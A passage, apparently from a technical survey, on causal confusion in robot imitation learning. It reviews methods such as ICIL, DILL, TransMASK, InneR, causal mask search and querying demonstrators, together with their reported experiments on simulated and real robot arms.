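Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on four simulated control tasks: Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander and the Atari game BeamRider. In the first three, they added copies of real state variables as nuisance variables. They left the copies unchanged in one training environment, doubled them in the other, and multiplied them by a random number between −1 and 1 in the test. In BeamRider, they rotated the picture 10 degrees to the left in one training environment and 10 degrees to the right in the other, and kept it upright in the test.

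With between 1 and 20 demonstrations per environment, ICIL consistently outperformed four existing imitation methods. Adding the IRM penalty to those methods generally didn't help and made training less stable. When Bica and colleagues removed parts of ICIL's training objective on CartPole, performance dropped most without the environment classifier.

These tests met ICIL's assumptions by design. The same expert acted in the same simulator, so the true state had the same distribution in both training environments. The doubled copies gave the classifier an obvious difference to find. The results show the method can work under those conditions, but real kitchens may not meet them.

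The healthcare experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The policy had to decide each hour whether a patient should be on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues made two training environments and one test environment, each with 2,000 patients, and added 20 artificial variables to the records. These variables matched the doctor's decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. Because the decision is yes or no, a policy can do well in training by predicting the opposite of an artificial variable, but those predictions are usually wrong in the test environment. The table shows how often each policy agreed with the doctors in the test environment.

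| Method | Without IRM penalty | With IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL (limits the rewards that the policy implies) | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE (matches the expert's distribution of states and actions) | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM (learns the policy and an energy function together) | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | – |

The IRM penalty changed agreement by between −2.8 and +0.8 percentage points. Grunenwald and colleagues obtained much larger gains on text, but they trained only a linear layer, whereas Bica and colleagues trained whole networks.

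ICIL beat the unmodified methods by a substantial 6 to 7 points in the healthcare test, but the test used artificial variables, not real differences between hospitals. It also used recorded data, so the policies' decisions never affected a patient's next measurement. It therefore can't show whether ICIL recovers from its own mistakes, which was the reason for going beyond a one-step penalty.

### Predicting the future without the scenery

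*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, from September 2026, applies a related idea to much larger policies that act on images and a written instruction. Its method, DILL, uses a program to make new versions of existing clips by changing the viewpoint, background, lighting, colours or camera noise, so it doesn't need recordings from several labelled environments.

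DILL first trains two video encoders on these clips. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for two versions of the same clip and different outputs for different clips. The domain encoder learns the reverse, giving similar outputs for different clips that have undergone the same change. An additional loss term discourages correlation between the two encoders' outputs.

The policy then learns from ordinary demonstrations. At each moment, it uses only the current image and the instruction to predict what the task encoder will output for the next stretch of video. It also forms a description of the present, which training keeps uncorrelated with the domain encoder's output. The part of the network that chooses the action receives both the prediction and the description.

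Training a policy to predict the future should help because the policy has to track the objects and the progress of the task. But static background, such as wallpaper, also appears in future images, so predicting ordinary images or features can also lead the policy to encode that background. DILL's prediction target is meant to exclude it.

The main test used Xing and colleagues' camera shortcut. In training, five simulated tasks appeared only from the left and five only from the right, and the test swapped the sides. A higher shortcut score again means that the robot more often did a task that training had shown from the current camera position.

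| Policy | Success, usual views | Success, halfway view | Success, swapped views | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Cloning, also trained on the altered clips | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| The same, predicting ordinary future features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

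The altered clips came from other collections of robot data, so they didn't break the link between camera and task in these demonstrations. Policies that merely trained on the clips kept the shortcut. The gain came from using the clips to separate task from scenery. DILL removed the shortcut just as well without predicting the future, though prediction improved performance from the usual views.

The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. In training, red targets appeared with a left camera and blue targets with a right one. When the pairing was reversed, plain cloning followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and went for the target that matched the camera in 47.2%. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials and never went for the camera-matched target. A version that learned from the task encoder's output for the present instead of the future also never went for that target,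 and it followed the instruction in 83.3% of trials.

DILL's robustness depended heavily on which feature changed. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks, its success rate averaged 69.1% across changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise. The best competing policy, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 57.7%, but did better than DILL when nothing changed (95.3% against 81.6%). When the wording of the instructions changed, DILL succeeded only 2.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Across all seven kinds of change in the benchmark, DILL scored 50.8% and OpenVLA-OFT 55.8%.

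A rewording that leaves the task the same is also a nuisance, but DILL's program altered only images. The method enforces invariance to the visual nuisances the designer lists and does not discover others.

Its developers also warn, as D'urso and colleagues did about shadows, that a visual factor can be a nuisance in one setting and relevant in another. For example, a background pattern may be a misleading cue in one scene but part of the layout the robot needs to take into account in another. But the real-arm results suggest that the method need not discard essential colour information, since the policy could still tell a red target from a blue one even though the alterations included colour changes.

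### Using the order of the recordings

Both ICIL and DILL need someone to group the recordings by environment or to choose harmless changes. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses the order of data collection and assumes that whatever drifts during collection is a nuisance. If a robot recorded demonstrations over a whole day, for example, the method would need only the gradual change in daylight, and nobody would have to divide the day into environments.

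The method detects change by measuring how far each new recording's features are from those of the most similar earlier recording, then ranking this distance among the previous ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the ranks are not random. If nothing changes, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. After a change in the lighting, the new recordings look unusual and the money can grow quickly. Training adds the gambler's winnings to the policy's loss, so the policy learns features in which the change is no longer visible.

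This worked about as well as IRM on a version of the coloured digits in which the link between colour and label weakened halfway through the data, although only IRM was given the time of the change. Majumdar also simulated a robot that had to put a red block in a bowl. The 300 demonstrations came in three batches, each with slightly different table and bowl colours, and the test used a much greener combination. Plain cloning did much worse on the test colours, while the new method remained reliable. But each demonstration consisted only of where to pick up the block and where to put it, so errors had little chance to build up, a problem Majumdar leaves to future work.

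The colors of the robot's table and bowl varied only in their blue and green components. Majumdar points out that features that ignored blue and green but responded to red would get past the detector and could still fail on a red table. The opposite error can occur when an essential feature changes over time. If the demonstrator moves the cups to a higher shelf on the second day, the penalty discourages the policy from using the cups' height.

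### Making features compete

*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) replaces environment labels with the assumption that each number in the policy's input describes either something relevant or something irrelevant, never a mixture. The positions of separate objects roughly fit this assumption, but the raw pixels of an image do not.

TransMASK multiplies the list of features, s, by a learned matrix M and gives the policy z = Ms. The weights in each row of M are positive and add to 1, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. TransMASK learns M from the ordinary imitation loss alone, and M stays the same throughout the task.

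In the one-dimensional coffee task, each row of M would divide its weight between the cup and the spot beside the bowl. As in plain behavioural cloning, the imitation loss favours the cup only if the bowl is sometimes away from its usual place. TransMASK can work without environment labels, but it still needs variation in the nuisance features.

In simulation, Parekh and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up, push and rotate objects among distractors, and then changed the table, the lighting and the objects' appearance. TransMASK usually did best, but every policy's success rate fell by at least 45%. They attribute much of TransMASK's drop to its image features, which don't separate cleanly into relevant and irrelevant numbers. The mask gave most of these features little weight but did not remove them completely.

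On a real robot arm with 20 to 25 demonstrations per task, TransMASK did significantly better than plain cloning once a white sheet covered the table. The size of its advantage is unclear, because the abstract gives an improvement of at least 30% in changed scenes but the introduction gives about 9%. Parekh and colleagues also warn that with a small dataset, the mask may keep irrelevant features that match the actions by chance.

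### Ignoring the same changes at similar moments

A fixed mask has to keep every feature that matters at any point in the task. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks one block on another. The second block's position is irrelevant while the robot reaches for the first block, but essential once the robot has picked up the first block.

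InneR, a method published in November 2026, assumes that a policy should ignore the same input changes at similar moments. It computes the policy's Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the action responds to a small change in each input. InneR groups the moments at which the policy currently responds to similar inputs and averages JᵀJ over each group. If there are n inputs and m action dimensions, the n − m smallest eigenvalues of this average are zero exactly when the policy ignores the same n − m independent directions of input change at every moment in the group. The penalty is the sum of these eigenvalues divided by the sum of all n.

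Suppose a one-dimensional reach takes the positions of the cup and the bowl as inputs, and J is (1, 0.2) at one moment and (1, −0.2) at another. Moving the bowl 1 cm to the right then shifts the reach 0.2 cm to the right at the first moment and 0.2 cm to the left at the second. The eigenvalues of the average of JᵀJ are 1 and 0.04, so the penalty is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. Removing the response to the bowl would reduce the penalty to zero.

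But the penalty is also zero if J is (0.5, 0.5) at both moments, because the policy then ignores the same combination of movements each time. InneR discourages erratic reactions to the bowl, but not a policy that follows the bowl consistently. Only the imitation loss can rule out such a policy, and only if the bowl is out of place in some demonstrations.

The simulated results are consistent with this. In one test, the irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct goal during training and none afterwards. InneR reduced the average final distance from the goal from 7.0 to 3.2 for an ordinary network, and from 5.2 to 2.7 for a diffusion policy. The correct goal was also among the inputs and predicted the action better than the irrelevant inputs did, so relying on it already gave a lower imitation loss. Older penalties that make a policy less sensitive to all inputs did worse than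 plain cloning, because they also weakened its response to the goal.

Grouping the moments also mattered. A version of the method that put all the moments in a training batch into a single group worked when the same inputs were always relevant, but failed when a switch determined which of two goals the robot should reach.

On a real robot arm, InneR raised a diffusion policy's average success across three tasks from 18% to 57% without more demonstrations. The benefit varied by task and type of policy. In a simulated drone landing, InneR generally helped an ordinary network but made little difference to a diffusion policy. Christie and colleagues found that training took five to six and a half times as long with InneR. The method has so far worked with lists of positions and other measurements, which another system must first extract from camera images.

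### Several demonstrators and one reward

Differences between demonstrators can also serve as environments. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume that several experts pursue the same goal but have different preferences, and apply the IRM penalty to a learned reward function instead of a policy. In a simple grid, three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, with far more demonstrations of one route than of the others. Ordinary methods overfitted to this uneven sample, while the penalised reward took account of all the routes. Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated walking and running robots, altered the robots' physical properties, and trained new policies on those rewards. When they varied body mass, the penalty improved performance for three robots and did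 no harm for the other two, although they chose the best penalty strengths separately for each robot. The "experts" in this test were existing policies with random noise in their actions, not people with different habits. With real demonstrators, the method could reveal that the choice of route doesn't matter, but a habit they all share would still look like part of the goal.

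## The case for testing features by intervention

A learner can find out whether a shared habit matters by intervening. It can depart from the habit and see whether the result is worse, or ask a demonstrator what to do in a situation where the habit and the goal call for different actions.

The reason to intervene is that recordings alone can't, in general, separate the causes of an action from the features that accompany it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers demonstrations in which something hidden influences both the state and the expert's action. By a result from causal inference, the expert's policy generally can't be recovered from such demonstrations without further assumptions. The data determine the policy uniquely if each hidden disturbance lasts a limited number of steps and simply adds to the action.

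No features are hidden in the cup-and-bowl example, but the recordings can't show which ones are essential there either, because they don't include every combination. Intervention is for cases like these, where the conditions Spencer and colleagues set for ordinary cloning don't hold.

### One network for every hypothesis

The best-known method is the one that de Haan and colleagues proposed in 2019. It treats each set of features as a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. With n features, a hypothesis is a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros in which 1 means that the policy may use the feature. There are 2ⁿ masks, too many to train a policy for each, so they train a single network f:

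π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G).

Here x ⊙ G is the observation with every masked feature replaced by zero. The network also receives the mask, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. Each training step draws a mask at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible features. After training, feeding the network a particular mask produces the policy for that hypothesis.

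This stage uses only the demonstrations, so it can't reveal which mask is right. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) tested the method without its second stage on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the median score was 36.2%, compared with 44.1% for plain cloning. Part of the gap may come from the method's compressed image features.

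The second stage tests the masks in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** The learner runs policies with random masks to collect states, and picks out the states where their predictions differ most. The expert says what they would do in each. A mask scores well if its policy predicts those answers.
- **Policy execution.** The learner runs the policy for one mask through a whole episode and uses the total reward as the mask's score. This needs no expert, but something has to measure how well the run went.

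### Four hypotheses about a brake light

Suppose the recordings of a driver contain only two features, whether a pedestrian is ahead and whether the dashboard brake light is on, and someone has cut the frames in which the driver first presses or releases the brake. The two features agree in every remaining frame, and the driver brakes in about 8% of them. The table shows what the four possible policies do in the two situations missing from the recordings.

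| Features the policy uses | Light on, no pedestrian | Light off, pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Brakes with probability 8% | Brakes with probability 8% |
| Pedestrian | Doesn't brake | Brakes |
| Light | Brakes | Doesn't brake |
| Both | Recordings don't determine this | Recordings don't determine this |
| Expert's answer | Don't brake | Brake |

One answer to "light on, no pedestrian" rules out the policy that uses only the light. It doesn't rule out the policy that uses only the pedestrian, or the one that uses neither, which gave the right answer a probability of 92%. The second query shows that the policy that uses neither is wrong, because it gave braking, the right answer in that case, a probability of only 8%.

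The policy that uses both features is trained on recordings in which they are either both present or both absent. Let its tendency to brake be a·(pedestrian) + b·(light) − c, where each feature is 1 or 0 and the car brakes if the total is positive. The recordings require c to be positive and a + b to be greater than c, but they don't determine how the weight divides between a and b. With the light on and no pedestrian, the total is b − c, so the car brakes if all the weight is on the light but not if it is all on the pedestrian. How training divides the weight depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the training method. The expert's answer can therefore rule out one trained version of this policy but not another. A version that matches the expert's answers to both queries behaves the same as the policy that uses only the pedestrian.

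Policy execution tests the same hypotheses on the road. The policy that uses only the light never brakes. The policy that uses both the light and the pedestrian encounters a combination missing from its training at the start of every stop, when the light is off and a pedestrian is ahead.

### Searching without trying every mask

Four masks are few enough to try them all, but 30 features give over a billion. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score:

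score(G) ≈ w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ + b.

After each trial, they fit the weights to all the scores so far by linear regression, then draw the next mask by including feature i with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−wᵢ/τ)),

where a larger τ makes the search more willing to try masks that look worse. At the end, they keep the features with positive weights. When the expert's answers supply the scores, the score has to be minus the prediction error. The published algorithm omits the minus sign, and without it the search would favour the worst masks.

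In the brake-light example, suppose that we run each policy once. The policy that uses only the pedestrian scores 5, the one that uses both features scores 1, and the other two score 0. The regression gives the pedestrian a weight of 3 and the light a weight of −2. With τ = 1, the next mask includes the pedestrian with probability 95% and the light with probability 12%.

For 30 features, the search has to estimate only 31 numbers, because it assumes that adding a feature changes the score by the same amount whichever other features the policy uses. The search can go wrong if two features are useful only together, such as the distance to a pedestrian and the speed of the car.

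### Results against DAgger

De Haan and colleagues compared their method with DAgger, in which the current policy acts, the expert labels the states it reaches, the policy is retrained on those labels, and the process repeats. The mask search should need fewer labels than DAgger because it uses them only to choose among policies it has already trained, while DAgger uses them to train the whole policy.

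The mask search earned more reward than DAgger from the same small number of queries on the two simplest tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and found the correct mask in both. Both tasks had the previous action added as a nuisance feature. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

Policy execution gave better final rewards than expert queries. After tens of episodes, it performed almost as well as policies trained without the nuisance. GAIL, which trains a policy until its runs resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper, though by then it outperformed the expert-query version.

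Policy execution improved on the confounded policy in all three Atari games and removed the effect of the printed action in Pong and UpNDown. Expert queries were ineffective, which de Haan and colleagues attribute to the imperfect match between agreeing with the expert and scoring well. A policy can agree with the expert in most states and still lose the game because of the few states where they disagree.

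### What the search requires

The search can only keep or drop whole features, so it works badly if one feature combines a cause and a nuisance. To measure this effect, de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the MountainCar inputs. MountainCar deducts one point per step, so scores nearer zero are better.

| Test | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of policy execution | −137 | −145 |
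| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that separate features are unnecessary. Their proof allows features to influence one another, but it doesn't show how a mask could remove information about the bowl from a number that also encodes the cup.

The search was applied to a simulated robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other arm. Six other cubes stood in fixed places during training and were absent from the test.

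| Policy | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 23% |
| Random mask | 48% |
| Best mask found | 82% |
| Mask that keeps every feature | 2% |
| Plain cloning with varied extra cubes | 34% to 91% |

Random masks alone account for a good part of the gain over plain cloning. The mask that keeps everything probably fails because the network rarely saw so many features at once in training. The method in the last row varied the number, position and colour of the extra cubes. It beat the mask search when scenes with few extra cubes were common enough, but it needed new demonstrations and the mask search did not.

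The image encoder in this experiment produces 153,600 numbers, so there are 2^153,600 possible masks. Even the linear shortcut has more unknowns than data points unless someone runs more than 153,600 episodes.

A trial also has to break the correlation. Running a policy does this for the brake light, because the policy's own braking switches the light on and off, but not for the bowl, which stays beside the cup whichever policy controls the arm. All the policies could then earn full reward on the usual counter, and the search would reveal nothing about the bowl until someone moved it.

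Trials can be dangerous too. In the brake-light example, the policy that uses only the light scores low because it fails to stop for a pedestrian, so the test should be run in a simulator. Querying an expert avoids the collision, but Spencer and colleagues point out that people often can't give good answers on demand because they have to choose each control quickly without feeling its effect.

Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find which states the learner reaches, then correcting in training for the difference between those states and the expert's. This requires no further expert help. In theory, it keeps the excess penalty proportional to the length of the run instead of its square. But the expert must have visited every state the learner reaches, at least occasionally. If the recordings contain no frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, reweighting them cannot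 add one.

### Varying only the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both expert queries and trials of half-trained policies. Their method needs control only over how each demonstration begins. They draw the starting state at random from a distribution that covers every possible state, and the expert continues from there.

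The method distinguishes the true state variables, such as the angle of a pole, from the features that an image encoder extracts. For each feature, it looks for a state variable that meets two conditions at the start of the demonstrations:

1. The variable is statistically related to the feature.
2. The variable is statistically related to at least one of the expert's actions in the first H steps.

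If a single variable meets both conditions, the feature may be a cause, and the policy keeps it. Otherwise, the method masks the feature at every time step.

The start of a drive differs from the middle because the driver has not yet acted. In the middle, the brake light and the pedestrian are related through the driver's earlier braking. In a randomly chosen opening scene, the light is unrelated to what is ahead, so no state variable links it to the driver's actions.

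Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that the causal relationships don't change over time, that the expert uses only features that reflect the true state, and that the expert reacts within H steps. It also assumes some technical conditions on the probabilities, including that the effects of real causal links don't cancel out in the data.

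The guarantee covers only one kind of error, so the method may still keep a nuisance feature, such as the cup's shadow, because the cup's position affects both the shadow and the reach. A second theorem shows that when the start is randomised, the method still masks every nuisance it would have masked without randomisation. Randomisation is essential in some cases, such as when the same hidden source of chance sets both the starting state and the nuisance.

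The experiments used two simulated tasks, CartPole (1,000 expert demonstrations) and Reacher (2,000). In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, a coloured square in the corner of the image showed the previous force on the cart. The encoder produced three features, and the method masked the one that recorded the square. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, the position of a red dot showed the previous two torques.

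In both tasks, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning. It approached the performance of a policy trained with a white patch over the nuisance, although a gap remained on Reacher. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the gap to features that the encoder had not fully separated. The tests suited the method because the first frame had no previous action to show, so its square or dot was random.

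For the coffee task, randomising the start would mean placing the cup and the bowl independently, which is already enough for plain cloning to work. The method helps more with features like the brake light, which become related to the action only after the demonstration begins.

### Removing the instruction

Another kind of test changes the input to a trained policy without changing the scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the written instruction from π0.5, the household-robot policy, on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. The policy still succeeded in 51.7% of trials, compared with 96.9% with the instruction. When they gave it a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, it carried out the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time.

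They then estimated the effect of the instruction by subtraction. If a₀ is the action without the instruction and a₁ the action with it, the robot carries out

a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

with ω = 1.5 for π0.5. Using a separately trained network to supply a₀, this raised success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. On a real arm, the correction combined well with new data. Across four unfamiliar tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded 8 times out of 40 after one demonstration of each task and 22 times after two. With the correction, it succeeded 20 and 30 times.

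Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, replace the subtraction with a projection. π0.5 turns random noise into an action in small steps, and at each step the network computes a velocity, which sets the direction of the next change. CofactVLA computes the velocity v₁ with the instruction and v₀ without it. It splits v₁ into a part that is parallel to v₀ and a part v⊥ that is perpendicular to it, and then uses

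v₁ + γ·v⊥, with γ = 2.

Suppose that v₀ is (1, 0), towards a familiar object, and v₁ is (1, 1). The part of v₁ perpendicular to v₀ is (0, 1), so the corrected velocity is (1, 3). The correction triples the perpendicular part but leaves the component towards the familiar object at 1, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as eliminating the visual bias. If the instruction has no effect on the policy's output, v₁ equals v₀ and the correction does nothing.

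CofactVLA also adjusts the network's internal features. It finds the directions in which the features vary more without the instruction than with it, and reduces each feature's component in those directions by 15%. The proof that this removes only nuisance information assumes that nuisance and task information already lie in separate directions, but separating them is the hard part of the problem.

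| Test | π0.5 | CofactVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Four real-robot tasks, usual scenes | 71.0% | 90.8% |
| The same tasks, changed scenes | 23.5% | 75.8% |

The real-robot results come from 100 trials per task and are by far the stronger evidence. In one task, π0.5 moved a tennis ball between plates in every trial, but never succeeded after the plates and tablecloth changed. On the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, CofactVLA succeeded 69.1% of the time, against 67.9% for the best competitor. That comparison left out π0.5, the model CofactVLA is built on, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed. Most of these tests changed the scene but kept the task, so they provide less evidence about whether the robot would follow a new instruction in a familiar scene.

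Removing an instruction shows what the network has learned, while moving an object or questioning the expert can show what the task requires. Fang and colleagues changed the instruction, and when they also took the familiar object out of the scene, average success on the new instructions across three policies rose from 20% to 40%.

CofactVLA can correct the policy without human input because its designers had already decided that the instruction should have more influence. The coffee robot has no such rule. Hiding either the bowl or the cup from its policy might change the reach, but neither result would show which object the person was reaching for.

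## The case for asking the demonstrator

The person who demonstrated the coffee task knows that the bowl was irrelevant and could tell the robot so in a few words. Asking is quicker than recording in thirty kitchens, but the main reason to ask is that relevance depends on what the person wants as well as on the scene. Two people could record identical demonstrations of an arm carrying coffee past a laptop, even if only one of them worries about spills on the keyboard. No analysis of the recordings can show which one worries, but the robot could find out by asking them about the laptop.

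### Three kinds of question

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguished three kinds of question that a robot can ask its teacher.

| Question | Example in the coffee task | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Label query | The robot makes a reach and asks whether it was right | A verdict on one whole movement |
| Demonstration query | The robot starts from an unusual position and asks the person to take over | A demonstration in a situation the robot chose |
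| Feature query | The robot asks whether the bowl's position matters | A general statement about the task |

Some answers eliminate more rules than others. Suppose the bowl in the cup-and-bowl example now stands 30 cm further left than usual. If the robot reaches for the spot beside the bowl and the person says that this was wrong, the answer eliminates the rule behind that reach but none of the other three. If the person instead demonstrates the reach, they go to the cup, which also eliminates the rule of aiming halfway between the cup and the bowl. It doesn't eliminate the rule of reaching for the nearest object to the right of the bowl, because that is still the cup. If the person says that the bowl doesn't matter, this eliminates all three rules that use it. But a robot can only ask whether the bowl matters if it already represents the bowl as a separate feature.

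Cakmak and Thomaz excluded questions that ask for the right action in a single state, because few people could specify the motor commands for a given pose of a robot arm. De Haan and colleagues later used this kind of question to test causal hypotheses.

Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people two videos of each of four tasks to find out what people ask when they are the learners. They had removed the tasks' everyday meaning, so that making a sandwich became stacking coloured circles. Before and during their own attempts, the participants could ask anything except what the task was for. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions in 25 minutes. On average, 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. The ban on asking about purpose probably raised the share of feature queries, since knowing a task's purpose would have answered many of them.

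Of the feature queries, 28% asked whether a feature mattered at all. The others asked whether it had to have a certain value (35%), whether it could have some other value (27%), or what values were possible (10%). So most of the questions were about how much a feature could vary without changing the task.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, the robot asked two scripted questions.

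| Question | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who ranked it smartest | People who ranked it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. Each kind of question always went with the same skill, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the question from the effect of the skill. A few people misunderstood the feature queries and needed the experimenter to repeat them. Without those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

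One label query was useful in a way the rankings don't measure. The robot poured cereal from a direction that nobody had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to push into that position by hand. This was a valid way to pour, so the robot would learn from a "yes" that the demonstrators' usual direction was not a requirement.

### Indifference and neglect

The robot in the 2012 experiment followed a script, but a working system has to decide what to ask about. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, which Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, bases this decision on how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If someone deliberately keeps a cup upright, its tilt should be nearly the same every time. Genua and colleagues also used variation, but Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying doesn't treat wide variation as proof that the demonstrator doesn't care about a feature.

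The method learns a reward function that adds up the person's preferences. It assumes that the probability of a demonstrated movement τ is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total over the movement of feature i, such as distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Earlier methods used a single β for all features, so they treated every inconsistency as a sign that the person didn't care about the feature.

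The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ. θ is zero if the person doesn't care about the laptop, while β is close to zero if they care but are concentrating on the cup. Both cases produce the same scattered distances, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish them.

### The variance test and the question

The robot uses a language model to shorten its list of candidate features. Merker and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a description of the task and asked, for each feature, whether a typical person would consider it necessary. They told the model to answer no if the feature's importance was unclear. Without this filter, the robot would ask about the distance to every apple and fork on the table, because irrelevant features also vary widely. But the filter is based on common opinion rather than the demonstrator's, so if the demonstrator has an unusual preference, such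 as keeping the coffee away from a particular bowl, the robot may discard that feature before it can ask about it.

The robot then computes the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations. Since a large variance for one feature may be normal for another, it compares each variance with two reference distributions, one from simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature and one from simulated demonstrators who ignore it. The robot looks for the set of unattended features that best explains all the variances together.

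A small example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose that there are ten demonstrations, and that a feature's variance averages v₁ if the person attends to it and v₀ if they don't. Suppose also that both reference distributions are chi-squared with nine degrees of freedom, scaled to these averages. An observed variance s² then favours "unattended" over "attended" by a factor of

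(v₁/v₀)^(9/2) · exp[(9s²/2)·(1/v₁ − 1/v₀)].

| Feature | v₁ | v₀ | Observed s² | Odds of unattended to attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the cup (degrees²) | 9 | 36 | 8 | 1 to 25 |
| Distance from the laptop (cm²) | 25 | 100 | 80 | 96 to 1 |
| Height above the table (cm²) | 16 | 64 | 30 | 1.1 to 1 |

If every set of features is equally likely beforehand, the robot flags the laptop and the height as essential. The evidence for the laptop is strong, but the height is barely more likely than not to be essential. The robot flags it anyway because the method picks the most probable set of features, however narrow the margin.

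The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle the flagged features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. This combines a feature query with a demonstration query, because the robot names the feature and the person answers by moving the arm. As a future extension, Merker and colleagues suggest first asking the person whether the feature matters.

### Giving old and new demonstrations different weights

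After the robot asks its question, it has two sets of demonstrations in which the demonstrator paid attention to different features. In the example, the ten original demonstrations are good evidence about tilt but poor evidence about height and distance from the laptop. If the robot simply pooled them with three new ones, the ten laptop distances the demonstrator chose without much care would outweigh the three chosen carefully.

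Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying therefore fits one set of preferences θ but gives each set of demonstrations its own β. For the original demonstrations, β is low for the flagged features and high for the others. For the new ones, it is the other way round. The robot minimises

[n₀·L(D₀; θ, β⁰) + n₁·L(D₁; θ, β¹)] / (n₀ + n₁),

where D₀ and D₁ are the original and new demonstrations, n₀ and n₁ are their numbers, and L is the average negative log-probability of a demonstration under the model. The low value of β means that the original distances from the laptop have little influence on θ for that feature. If the distances still vary widely in the new demonstrations, where β is high, the robot concludes that the person is indifferent.

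Merker and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with an arm that carried coffee across a table. The arm had to keep the cup upright and low while avoiding a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator ignored one or two of these four features in ten initial demonstrations, then responded to questions with up to five more demonstrations. When the demonstrator ignored one feature, the method recovered the reward better than asking about random features did, and nearly as well as a version that was told which feature had been ignored. When the demonstrator ignored two, the advantage depended on which two. The method also worked when the list of features included four irrelevant objects.

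These simulated demonstrators followed the same probability model that the robot used to interpret them, so conditions were ideal for the variance test. A real person's attention can shift mid-movement. The test also treats the features' variances as independent, but features can affect one another. When the simulated demonstrator ignored height, for example, the initial reward was already high because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights.

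### The study with 12 people

Merker and colleagues asked 12 participants to demonstrate two tasks to a real robot arm under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked to see the task. In another, it first carried out the movement it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Each participant gave three demonstrations per task in every condition. Merker and colleagues added these to a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured the change in reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test movements.

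| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current movement | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, though the improvement was only about 2% of the scale. The study did not test whether the robot could detect neglected features, because the explanation always named the right one. The participants also knew all four objectives and heard them again before each condition, so someone who had never thought about the laptop might respond differently.

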